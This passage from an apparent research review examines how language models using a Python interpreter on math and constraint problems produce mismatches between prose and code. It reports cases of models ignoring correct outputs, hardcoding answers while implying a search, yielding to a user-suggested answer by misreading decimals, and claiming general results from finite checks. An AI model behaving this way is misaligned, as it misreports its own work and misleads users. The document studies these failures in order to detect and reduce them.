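In Python, `//` rounds down, so the program computes 3 buses, which would leave ten pupils behind. With 120 pupils, the comment would still misdescribe the operation, but 3 would be the correct answer.

All four programs run without an error. Python stops when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as a call to a missing function or a division by zero. It does not receive the question or the prose, and it discards the comments, so we could replace the reasoning rᵢ with a description of some other calculation and the output oᵢ would stay the same. A successful run is therefore no evidence that the code matches the prose. To find a mismatch, someone has to compare the program with the text (an LLM judge can attempt this) or test the program on a case with a known answer.

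Running a program with new numbers can expose a value that was typed in when it should have been computed. Gao and colleagues relied on programs having no such values when they built their version of GSM8K with large numbers. To get new reference answers, they took programs that had solved the original questions, changed a starting value and ran them again. This works only if everything else in the program follows from the starting values. They acknowledge that a right answer does not guarantee a right program, and they checked 25 programs by hand and found them all correct. With a sample of 25, up to about 11% of the programs could still be faulty (at 95% confidence).

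Gao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about Olivia, who has $23. In the harder version she has $15,687, but the matching line of code sets the amount to 15678. This is presumably a typo in the paper, but Python would run the line without raising an error.

### Do comments and variable names matter?

The interpreter ignores comments and variable names, but they affect how well the model solves problems. Codex solved fewer math problems when Gao and colleagues replaced the variable names in its example programs with single letters, even though the programs still did the same calculations. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers added comments. In the example about Olivia, `money_initial = 23` became `a = 23`, and the comment version put "Olivia has $23" above that line.

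With single-letter variable names and no comments, the solve rate fell below the 63.1% that the model reached by reasoning in prose. Compressing the calculation also lowered the solve rate. On GSM8K, it was 47.8% when the examples returned a single expression such as `5 + 2 + 2`, compared with 72.0% when they named each step in the usual format.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on questions about dates and about the colours of objects on a table. Removing the comments but keeping meaningful variable names lowered accuracy slightly. Also replacing the names with random characters lowered accuracy below that of ordinary chain of thought.

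Lyu and colleagues found that comments added little when the names were already meaningful. Accuracy on GSM8K was 72.8% without comments in the prompt and 72.3% with the full prompt. But on a test about family relationships, removing the comments reduced accuracy from 58.9% to 9.3%. The programs for that test use a notation that Lyu and colleagues invented, so the model had seen no such code in training and probably needed the explanation.

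On word problems, then, the model needs some text that connects the code to the question, and good names are usually enough. If comments hardly affect accuracy, a wrong comment will often leave the answer unchanged, and an answer filter will keep it in the training data.

These experiments removed descriptions or made them meaningless, but neither paper tested false ones. A false description could do more harm than none, because a model that has just written "rounded up to whole buses" may then treat an unrounded number as if it had been rounded up.

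### When the program copies an answer from the prose

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how programs relate to the prose before them. A formalizer is a model meant to translate a problem into a program and let the computer search for a solution. Amonkar and colleagues wanted to know how often models solve the problem in prose first, and whether the program then computes anything itself.

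They used 100 problems from each of four datasets:

- Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that suits everyone.
- Meeting Planning asks for a route across a city that meets as many friends as possible.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles.
- BlocksWorld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs in Python and in a language where the model states the constraints and a separate solver does the search (PDDL for BlocksWorld, Z3 for the rest). Amonkar and colleagues could not use Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini because those return at most a summary of their reasoning. DeepSeek's model changed between runs, so they kept its results in only one language per dataset, which left 2,000 solutions.

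The prompts for Python and Z3 told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose. The models mostly did both. In 85% of cases, they tried out or ruled out possible values in prose, and in 77% they reached a complete answer there before writing the program.

Amonkar and colleagues then labeled each program by how much of that answer it inherited (took from the prose without computing). The last column below covers the cases where the prose answer was wrong.

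| Label | What the program does | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints the answer from the prose and computes nothing | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Computes an answer, but with some decisions from the prose typed in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches, but in an order or with a tie-break that leads to the answer in the prose | 28 | 2 of 2 |
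| Independent | Searches under all the constraints | about 1,630 | 27 of 84 |

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) inherited something. All 47 hardcoded programs were written in Python by GPT-OSS, and 40 of them were for Meeting Planning. In one, the model had worked out a plan to leave Nob Hill at 10:58, travel for 17 minutes and meet Robert at 11:15. The program just printed a list of sentences that already contained those times.

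That program passed because the itinerary was valid. All 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer worked out in the prose passed, and the 19 with a wrong answer failed. An answer filter would have kept the 26 and removed the 19, and the outputs of those 26 would have looked no different from those of programs that had done a real search. If the prose before a hardcoded program says the code will search, the trace has a prose-to-code mismatch. Otherwise it is a case of redundant code.

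A program can also be independent and still reflect what the model had already worked out. In one Calendar Scheduling problem, Frank does not want to meet after 9:30. The model wasn't sure whether the meeting had to start or end by then. In its prose, it found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only time that worked, then decided to require an end by 9:30 "to be safe". The other reading would have given the same answer, since another participant was busy from 9:30. But with a different calendar, the stricter condition could have ruled out a valid meeting.

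Amonkar and colleagues used a script to compare program outputs with the answers in the prose. Among independent programs, the two were identical in 1,027 of the 1,174 cases where both existed (88%). Across all kinds of program, they differed in about 2% of cases for Calendar Scheduling and about 21% for Meeting Planning in Python. Not all of these differences are errors, because some problems have several valid solutions, and in Meeting Planning the answer extracted from the prose sometimes combined two itineraries that the model had considered separately.

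The labels come from an LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B. It agreed with a human who had not seen its labels in 103 of 110 cases on whether a paragraph of prose was solving the problem. The evidence for the program labels is weaker. The judge agreed with a second model on 19 of 20 programs, but some examples in the judge's prompt came from the second model's labels. A human agreed with the judge on 38 of another 40, after seeing its reasons. In both disagreements, the judge had labeled inheritance where there was none. The human was one of the researchers, and no second person labeled the same cases. The 9% is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the split between partly fixed, steered and independent programs is less certain than the hardcoded count, because a program that only prints text is easy to recognise.

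These rates don't transfer directly to math traces. All four tasks are constraint problems, where a program usually has to search through many possibilities. In a math trace, some reasoning before the code is normal and often necessary, and the model can write more prose after the run. The models also did more of the solving in prose when they wrote Python, the usual language of math traces, than when they used Z3 or PDDL. Inheritance could therefore be more or less common in math than 9%, but it probably happens the same way, with the program copying a wrong value from the prose.

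Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways to stop the models from solving the problems in prose. A warning in the prompt reduced the number of hardcoded programs from GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning from 40 to 0 or 1, depending on the wording. But GPT-OSS still typed decisions into 15 programs with one wording and 7 with the other, compared with 11 without a warning.

Giving the models five problems in one prompt, each needing its own program, cut solving in prose by 62% per problem. But overall reasoning shrank by almost as much, and accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

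Hiding the numbers from the model worked best. The prompt replaced the times with labels such as T1 and T2, and the program received the real values only when it ran. Without those values, the model could not work out an answer in prose and copy it into the code. Solving in prose fell by 97%, and accuracy did not suffer. For GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, partly because programs that would have repeated a wrong answer from the prose now had to search for one. The same approach might work for math problems whose numbers can be separated from the question, although many competition problems depend on their particular numbers.

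### When the program is right and the plan is wrong

A mismatch can be a correction, since a model may notice a flaw in its plan while writing the program and fix it there. The formalizer study gives some idea of how often this happens. In the 84 cases where the prose had a wrong answer and the program was independent, 27 programs produced a correct answer, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the prose, and 20 were wrong in some other way. So when the program departed from a wrong answer, it was right slightly more than half the time (27 of 47).

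But programs also differ from prose answers that are right. Of the 147 independent programs whose output differed from the prose, only 27 (18%) corrected a mistake. In most of the others, the prose answer was valid, and the program either found another valid solution or introduced an error. A mismatch is a reason to check both versions, and there is no general rule for which one to trust.

The 37 repeated errors also weaken the case for treating agreement as confirmation. A program can search independently and still repeat a mistake, because the same model wrote both parts and may have misread the question both times. (Or the judge may have missed some copying.)

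This makes it risky to filter traces by whether the code's output matches the answer in the prose. Such a filter would keep nearly all the hardcoded programs, since 44 of the 45 that Amonkar and colleagues could compare printed what the prose had found, and it would remove all 27 corrections. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues enforced all three of their rules for comments and code, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.0% to 75.0%, so some of the solutions that broke the rules must have been useful.

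An answer filter, by contrast, keeps the correction, but it also keeps the flawed plan above it, and a model trained on the trace learns to write both. Ideally, the trace would include a note about the change, for instance that the program excludes the multiples of 15, which the plan did not account for. If the model did not write such a note, a developer could rewrite the plan to match the program, but the trace would no longer be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

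## How often do models ignore or misread the output?

After a program runs, the model can still overrule a correct output or misreport it. Xu and colleagues made the largest count of such cases, using an LLM judge to review more than 32,000 traces. They call a trace "Tool Ignored" when the tool returned the correct result but the model kept to its own reasoning and gave a wrong answer.

### Conflicts in wrong answers

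The traces came from four open models, ToRL-7B, VerlTool-7B, SimpleTIR-7B and Effective TIR-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. All four build on Qwen2.5-7B and were trained to use Python by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted towards solutions that earn more reward.

The judge received each trace together with the question, the reference answer and a reference solution. It had to choose one of three labels:

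- The model's reasoning conflicts with an output, and the model goes with its reasoning.
- The model's reasoning conflicts with an output, and the model goes with the output.
- Neither of these applies.

Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict. In more than half of those conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues then used a second prompt to have the judge decide whether the code's result was correct. By this measure, Tool Ignored made up at least 15% of the errors for every model on each of four datasets (GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math).

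Their main example is the earlier problem about the curve y = ½x² − 9, which asks for the square of its smallest distance from the origin. The squared distance from the origin to a point is x² + y². With u = x², this becomes

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81 = (u − 16)²/4 + 17

The squared term is never negative, so the minimum is 17, at u = 16. This corresponds to the points (4, −1) and (−4, −1), where 16 + 1 = 17.

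The model worked out 18 in prose and wrote that it would verify this with Python. The program returned 17.0000000000000. The model then repeated the steps by hand, got 18 again, and concluded that "the manual calculation was correct after all". Putting x = 4 into the equation would have ruled out 18 as the minimum. Xu and colleagues leave the derivation out of the published example, so we don't know where the 18 came from, but it is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis. This resembles the "code result distrust" that Li and colleagues saw in DeepSeek-R1, except that here it led to a wrong answer as well as extra tokens.

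In another example, a problem asks how many sides a convex polygon has if all but one of its interior angles add up to 1070°. The angles of a polygon with n sides add up to 180(n − 2) degrees. Eight sides give 1080°, which leaves 10° for the missing angle, and no other n leaves an angle between 0° and 180°. The program tried each n in turn and returned 8. The model wrote that there must be an error in the reasoning or the code. It then checked that 10° was a valid angle, which supports the program's answer, but it answered 12, which would make the missing angle 730°.

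### From errors to all traces

The audit's headline figures are the share of wrong answers that contain a conflict, and the rate over all traces would be quite different. ToRL-7B, for instance, gets 82.2% of MATH-500 right, so if half of its wrong answers contain a conflict, those traces make up about 9% of the total. If 5% of its right answers also contain a conflict, the overall rate is 13%, and if 20% do, it is 25%. Xu and colleagues measured conflicts in right answers, but they show the result only in a bar chart without numbers and don't discuss it.

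Tool Ignored is easier to convert to a share of all traces, because by definition it occurs only in traces with wrong answers. If ToRL-7B made its usual number of errors in the audited runs, 15% of its errors would be 2.7% of all its traces on MATH-500. On Minerva Math, where it gets 33.5% of problems right, 15% of its errors would be 10% of all its traces.

The share of errors that involve a conflict also doesn't measure how many errors the conflicts caused. Models make more mistakes in both their reasoning and their code on hard problems, so the two will disagree more often on those problems even if the models handle each disagreement sensibly. Where the reasoning and the output were both wrong, accepting the output would not have fixed the error.

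Filtering training data by final answer removes every Tool Ignored trace, since all of them end in a wrong answer, but keeps traces in which the model overruled an output and was right. One therefore cannot tell from the filtered dataset how often overruling an output fails.

All these figures depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues don't name it or report how often it agreed with a human. Suppose it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true conflict rate of 50% would be measured as 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel. But if the same judge reported Tool Ignored in 15% of errors, the true figure would be only about 6%. The claim that conflicts are common in wrong answers is therefore more reliable than the 15% figure for Tool Ignored.

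The judge's error rate may be higher than 10%. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared LLM judges with humans on traces from agents that use tools. Agreement ranged from κ = 0.21 to κ = 0.72 over 17 combinations of judge and prompt (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Those traces weren't mathematical, and judging is easier with a reference solution. But a judge that can see that the final answer is wrong may be more likely to report a conflict.

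The wording of the second prompt is also a problem, because it covers whether the code's result is correct, including "correct answer and correct thinking", but not whether the model ignored that result. In a trace for the 1001 problem, for example, the program might correctly count 333 multiples of 3 and the model might later make a mistake in the subtraction. The final answer would then be wrong even though the model did not ignore the code's correct output. Xu and colleagues may have applied this prompt only to traces that already had a conflict, which would exclude such cases, but they don't make this clear.

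The prompt for SimpleTIR-7B, one of the four models, describes the code's result as "only auxiliary" and lets the model accept or reject it. The other three models had no such instruction and also reached the 15% mark, so the prompt cannot explain the whole effect.

### Should the model always defer to the output?

A model that accepted every output would have answered both of the examples above correctly, but a flawed program can return a wrong output. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models each question twice, once with tools and once without. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two general knowledge and science tests. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of the questions. The answer with tools was right on 7.2% of all questions, the answer without tools on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%.

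For GPT-4o, choosing the answer with tools would have been right more often, but still wrong in about half of the conflicts. The reverse was true for QwQ-32B. Its answers with and without tools differed on 75.4% of the questions, and the answer without tools was right on 33.4%, compared with 5.6% for the answer with tools. QwQ presumably used the tools badly, and always trusting them would have made it much less accurate. These conflicts are between two separate attempts, so they aren't mismatches within one trace. Cheng, Pan and Amiri also report that GPT-4o chose the wrong source about 42% of the time in either direction, but they define this measure in two incompatible ways, so the figure is hard to use.

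Xu and colleagues therefore look for a signal of when to trust the tool. Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), takes the signal from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. ATTC works as follows, without any further training:

1. The model writes its reasoning and a program. When it reaches the marker that introduces the tool's output, ATTC pauses it and extracts the program.
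2. For each token in the program, ATTC takes the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at that position.
3. It combines these values p₁, p₂, …, pₙ into a confidence score, C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which is their geometric mean.
4. It compares C with a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.96.
5. If C is at or above the threshold, ATTC inserts a sentence that begins "I have great confidence in the code above" and tells the model to believe the result. If C is lower, the sentence begins "I have no confidence in the code above" and tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its line of reasoning.
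6. The model continues from there.

A single low value lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, 49 of them with a top probability of 0.99 and one with 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.974, but the geometric mean is 0.959, just under the threshold, so the model would be told to rethink. Xu and colleagues also chose the geometric mean to avoid a length bias, and it does stop long programs from scoring low merely because they multiply more probabilities. But a single low-probability token also affects the score less in a longer program. If the program had 100 tokens, the same 0.2 would give a score of 0.974, and the model would be told to trust the result. Many of the mismatches described earlier involve only one token, such as the upper limit of a range, so a long program could hide them.

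### What the remedy achieves

Xu and colleagues tested ATTC on eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The last two columns below separate Minerva Math, a set of university-level quantitative questions, from the other four benchmarks (MATH-500, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023).

| Model | Average before | Average with ATTC | Gain on Minerva Math | Mean gain on the other four |
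|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8 | 60.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5 | 61.2 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| VerlTool-7B | 54.2 | 58.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 | 61.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7 | 69.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0 | 37.4 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1 | 55.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

For the four 7B models, about half of the total gain comes from Minerva Math. Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Its numerical questions may suit an instruction to copy the program's result, or the instruction may have changed how the models formatted their answers. Some of the other gains were measured on few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so VerlTool-7B's 3.3-point gain there amounts to one more correct answer.

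The size of the overall gain is at least plausible. ToRL-7B gets 45.2% of the benchmark problems wrong on average. If 15% of those errors were cases of Tool Ignored, fixing all of those cases would add almost 7 points, more than the 5.2 that ATTC added. Xu and colleagues also found fewer cases of Tool Ignored with ATTC than without it. The four models in that comparison also generated 5% to 11% fewer tokens on average.

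Varying the threshold gives some evidence that the confidence score is informative. Accuracy drops both with a low threshold, when the model is nearly always told to trust, and with a very high one, when it is nearly always told to rethink. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 all worked well. Xu and colleagues plot this on the same five benchmarks they use to report the gains, so the choice of 0.96 may slightly inflate those gains. But three of the 7B models also improved by 4.4 to 6.7 points on AIME 2025, which was not among those five.

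A program can score high and still be wrong, which Xu and colleagues don't list among the method's limitations. The score measures how predictable the program was to the model that wrote it. A loop over `range(1, 1001)` is very common in Python, so a model that overlooks the upper limit may still write it with near certainty. In the version of the 1001 problem where the program prints 467, a high score would trigger the instruction to accept that result.

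The score is based on the idea that sound reasoning leads to higher-confidence code than flawed reasoning does. To support this, Xu and colleagues used a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps, to score the prose before each program. Higher grades went with higher confidence. However, this test does not measure whether the program returned the right result, which is the information needed when the prose and the program conflict.

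The main example for ATTC fits the paper's argument badly. The reasoning before the program had wrongly arrived at 18, but the program's confidence score was 0.974. ATTC helped because the program was sound even though the reasoning before it was wrong. In the polygon example, the score was 0.968. Both scores are so close to the threshold that raising it to 0.98, still within the range that worked well, would have triggered the instruction to rethink.

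Some cases of Tool Ignored remained even with a correct instruction inserted, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the models' failure to follow it fully. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a similar problem in a task where models had to predict what a piece of code would return. When given the verified result of a calculation they had got wrong, models sometimes failed to incorporate it into their reasoning or made new errors while revising.

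The sentences ATTC inserts make the trace less faithful, as the hints from Li and colleagues did. But ATTC at least chooses its sentence based on a measurement of the particular program, whereas the hint not to doubt Python never changed.

### Misread decimals and a suggested answer

Overruling an output is easy to spot because the model usually writes that it is rechecking the result. A misreading is harder to spot because the model appears to accept the output but reports a different value. In a worked example from Moshkov and colleagues, 251 in the output became 291 in the next sentence.

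A small 2024 experiment shows how a hint in the prompt can lead a model to misread its code's output. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 500 questions from a multiple-choice version of MATH, either in prose or by writing and running Python. In half of the runs, the prompt included an answer suggested by the user. The researchers wanted to know whether code would protect the model from a wrong suggestion, since a program has to compute its result rather than argue for it.

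| | No suggestion | Suggested answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 88.2% | 83% | 5.2 |
| Python | 95.8% | 90.7% | 5.1 |

Python made GPT-4o more accurate, but the suggestion lowered accuracy by about five points both with Python and in prose. The relative increase in errors was larger with Python, where the error rate more than doubled, from 4.2% to 9.3%. In prose it rose by less than half, from 11.8% to 17%. With 500 questions, each drop is probably real, but the sample is too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points between the two drops, so the result doesn't rule out that code gives some protection.

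When GPT-4o followed the suggestion in the Python runs, it usually wrote a correct or mostly correct program and then misread the output. In most of these cases, the program printed a decimal, the answer options were fractions, and the model converted the decimal to the suggested fraction even though the two were not equal.

One problem was to find the probability that four students, picked at random from a class of 28, include at least two of the top three in geography. There are 20,475 ways to pick four students. Of these, 900 include exactly two of the top three and 25 include all three, so the probability is 925/20,475, or 37/819. GPT-4o's program correctly returned about 0.0452. The model then answered 51/3448, which was the suggested option. That fraction is about 0.0148, less than a third of the program's output.

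The conversion is a weak point because it happens in prose, after the last program has run. It is also harder than it looks. The fractions 37/819 and 7/155 both round to 0.0452, so nobody could recover the right one from the rounded decimal alone. With a list of options, the model could have divided each one out and compared. It could also have avoided the conversion by having Python print an exact fraction:

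```python
from fractions import Fraction
from math import comb
print(Fraction(3 * comb(25, 2) + comb(25, 1), comb(28, 4)))
```

This prints 37/819. The model would then have had to contradict the output openly to give the suggested answer.

Less often, the program itself was wrong. In another question, three red and three blue lamps are placed in a row at random, and three of the six are switched on at random. The question asked for the chance that the leftmost lamp is red and the leftmost lit lamp is also red. These events are not independent, because the leftmost lamp may also be the leftmost lit lamp, and the answer is 7/20. GPT-4o's program returned 0.5, which matched the suggested ½. The researchers attribute this to treating the two events as independent, but that alone would have given ¼, so the program presumably had another fault. The model reported the output accurately, so comparing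 the output with the final answer would not have revealed the error.

The researchers describe several misreadings but give no count, and they mention only one program that produced the suggested answer. Since GPT-4o got 4.2% of the questions wrong in Python without any suggestion, some of the errors would have occurred anyway. The experiment also doesn't show how often models misread output under ordinary prompts, because it pressured the model to reach a particular answer.

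The effect was also much smaller than in earlier work on GPT-3.5-turbo, where a suggested answer cut accuracy by up to 36.3 points on mostly non-mathematical tasks. The difference may be due more to the questions than to the model, because GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5 points when the researchers gave it the same math questions.

### Newer models, but different tasks

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the four models in the audit are small. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for math traces from the strongest current models. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has the closest measurement. It tested 19 models, including Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on lookups in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

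In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool that returned a planted value contradicting what the model was likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. A model that used the tool properly would report the planted value. Soni counted a response as "Result-Ignore" if the model called the tool but didn't use the returned data. A fixed rule and two LLM judges each labeled every response, and the majority label was final.

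For 17 of the 19 models, the Result-Ignore rate was between 0.67% and 5.48% of these tasks. The exceptions were two older Llama models, Llama-3.1-70B (11.17%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.43%). Size alone doesn't explain the higher rates, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same family as the four audited models, had a rate of 5.11%.

These figures look much lower than the 15% from Xu and colleagues, but Soni divides by all the tasks that needed a tool, whereas the 15% is a share of errors. When we convert the 15% to a share of all traces, the estimate for ToRL-7B on MATH-500 is 2.7%, which is within Soni's range. Only the estimates for the harder benchmarks are clearly above that range.

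The labels are also uncertain. The three raters agreed on whether a response was Result-Ignore 86% of the time, so they disagreed more often than most models ignored a result. The fixed rule is stricter because it can count a paraphrased value as ignored. Under that rule, the median rate across the 17 models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have stronger priors about figures like share prices, which compete with the tool's value, but doesn't claim that this is the cause.

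If that explanation is right, the problem could be worse in math than in lookups. In a lookup, the model has at most a remembered number that conflicts with the tool's output, whereas in a math trace it may have just written a page of derivation that ends in a different number. Rechecking those steps can give the same wrong result, as it did with the 18. Soni's tasks gave the models little opportunity for this because each response was limited to 1,024 tokens.

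Stronger models make fewer mistakes in their derivations, so conflicts with the output should become rarer. But when the two do conflict, the derivation is also more likely to be correct, which makes it harder to choose between them. Newer models can also accept outputs blindly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) documents frontier models that adopt corrupted results. A low rate of ignored outputs is therefore a good sign only if the model can still recognise a wrong output.

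## When does the prose claim more than the code established?

A model can run a sound program, report the output accurately and still draw a conclusion that the output does not support. Suppose the question is whether 61y² + 1 can be a perfect square when y is a positive integer, and the model runs this search:

```python
from math import isqrt
found = []
for y in range(1, 1_000_001):
    n = 61 * y * y + 1
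    if isqrt(n) ** 2 == n:
        found.append(y)
print(found)
```

The program prints an empty list, which shows only that 61y² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive y up to a million. The model writes that 61y² + 1 is never a perfect square, but it is one when y = 226,153,980 and for infinitely many larger values.

### A value, a search and a proof

Computing a value settles a single case, such as whether an expression equals 1526 when y = 5. Searching a range settles every case in that range, but a statement about all integers also needs an argument for the cases the code didn't check.

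That argument can be short. The remainder of n² when divided by 4 depends only on the remainder of n, so squaring 0, 1, 2 and 3 is enough to show that no square leaves a remainder of 2. Unlike the loop over a million numbers above, a loop over these four proves the result for all integers.

If the program had found a suitable y, that one value would have answered the question. It found none, which rules out only the values in the range it searched.

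Prose that goes further than this is an output-to-prose mismatch, as in the ToRA trace where the model said a sum had no simple value because SymPy had not found one. An answer filter will usually keep a trace that generalizes from thousands of checked cases, since the pattern often does hold in general. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an evaluation on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that models often extended patterns from small cases without proof. This may work when a problem asks only for a number, but it fails when the problem asks for a proof. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), which covers models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lists the same error as "proof by example". An interpreter probably makes the error more tempting, because a model can use it to check many more cases, which makes the pattern look more convincing.

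The limit of a search can be a guess. In one trace from Cheng and colleagues, on a problem about sums of signed powers of two, the model limits the exponents to "at most maybe 5" before writing the program. The model had no working interpreter and invented its outputs, but a real run would have had the same unsupported limit.

### Tool-Induced Myopia

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this habit in detail. They call it Tool-Induced Myopia, and define it as a model with a code interpreter narrowing its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The definition assumes that the model calls the tool correctly and that the code runs without errors. It excludes code that does a calculation within a complete derivation. (The peer-reviewed version by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics.)

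One of their examples asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one set by algebra, {6, …, 11}, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script to try every pairing for each starting number up to some bound. The script also found the sets starting at 1 and 2. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions", and in the next sentence gave the three sets as the answer.

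The answer is right, and the missing argument is short. The sum of two of the products is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The difference between these two expressions is

n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3)

which is positive for every n above 6. The sum is then always too large, so only the values from 1 to 6 need checking. The model had already written n² − 3n − 18 = 0 in its algebra, but it used the equation only to find n = 6.

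Another problem asks how many cells of a 7 × 7 board a chess piece can visit without repeating one, if it starts in a corner and moves like a king but cannot stay in the same column. o4-mini correctly answered 43 and mentioned that a computer search could find such a path. A path would prove that 43 is possible, but to rule out 44 the model referred to a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave. An easy argument is that every move switches between odd and even columns, and the even columns have only 21 cells, so the piece can visit at most 22 cells in the odd columns and at most 43 in total.

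Tool-Induced Myopia covers more than overstatement. It also includes solutions that omit a derivation without claiming to have one. In these solutions, the prose still agrees with the code's output.

### The benchmark and the results

To measure the problem, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected them from about 3,500 problems. Two of the researchers labeled 40 random problems, and both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of those it had judged to fit this description. Up to a quarter of the benchmark may therefore not clearly fit it, for instance because code alone would be enough.

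They used 1,000 of the problems for evaluation and the rest for developing and training a remedy. Seven models attempted the evaluation problems with and without a code interpreter. There were four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of problems with the right final answer.
- **Win rate** comes from a comparison of the same model's two solutions, which GPT-5 receives in random order. It scores each from 0 to 5 for errors in logic, assumptions, creativity (the choice of strategy) and algebra or arithmetic. The solution with the lower average wins.
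- **Missing steps** is the share of steps in the reference solution that GPT-5 could not find in the model's solution.
- **Step score** comes from a process reward model.

The last three measures cover only problems with correct final answers, because the researchers wanted to assess reasoning quality separately from accuracy. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage without the tool, then with it.

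| Model | Accuracy | Win rate | Missing steps | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
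| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the models got more answers right with the interpreter but did worse on all three measures of reasoning. The gap in reasoning tended to widen as the number of tool calls increased. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped solutions by number of calls (0–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12 or more). In the groups with more calls, the solutions without tools won more often, missing steps generally increased and step scores fell. The trend reversed for some models in the top group, which contained few solutions. The length and complexity of the code did not correlate significantly with missing steps.

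According to GPT-5, access to the tool led to fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic but, in nearly all cases, more errors in logic, assumptions and strategy. Fewer solutions were free of errors.

Two of the researchers read 70 solutions, ten from each model. They chose the ones with the most missing steps among solutions that had a right answer, lost the comparison with the version without tools, and contained an error according to the process reward model. They found Tool-Induced Myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). In weaker models' solutions, it was often marked by phrases such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5 tended to replace a derivation with the code's result without comment.

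### How much do the measures prove?

The increase in missing steps is the most consistent result, appearing in all seven models. But it averages only 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a step in a ten-step solution. Even without a tool, the models missed 46% of the reference steps, though their answers were right. Many of those steps presumably belong to a different route to the same answer. A valid proof that reduces the problem to a few cases and checks them by program could miss nearly all the steps of an algebraic reference solution. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can penalise valid alternative solutions.

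The win rate is less consistent across models. The abstract reports that solutions without tools won "up to 41.5% more often", which is the ratio of their 58.6% win rate for GPT-4.1-mini to the 41.4% rate with tools. The difference is 17.2 percentage points. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary by the researchers' own laboratory, presents the ratio as the margin by which models without tools outperform those with them. For Claude Opus 4, the same calculation gives solutions *with* tools a 41.9% advantage, and solutions with tools also won slightly more often for o4-mini.

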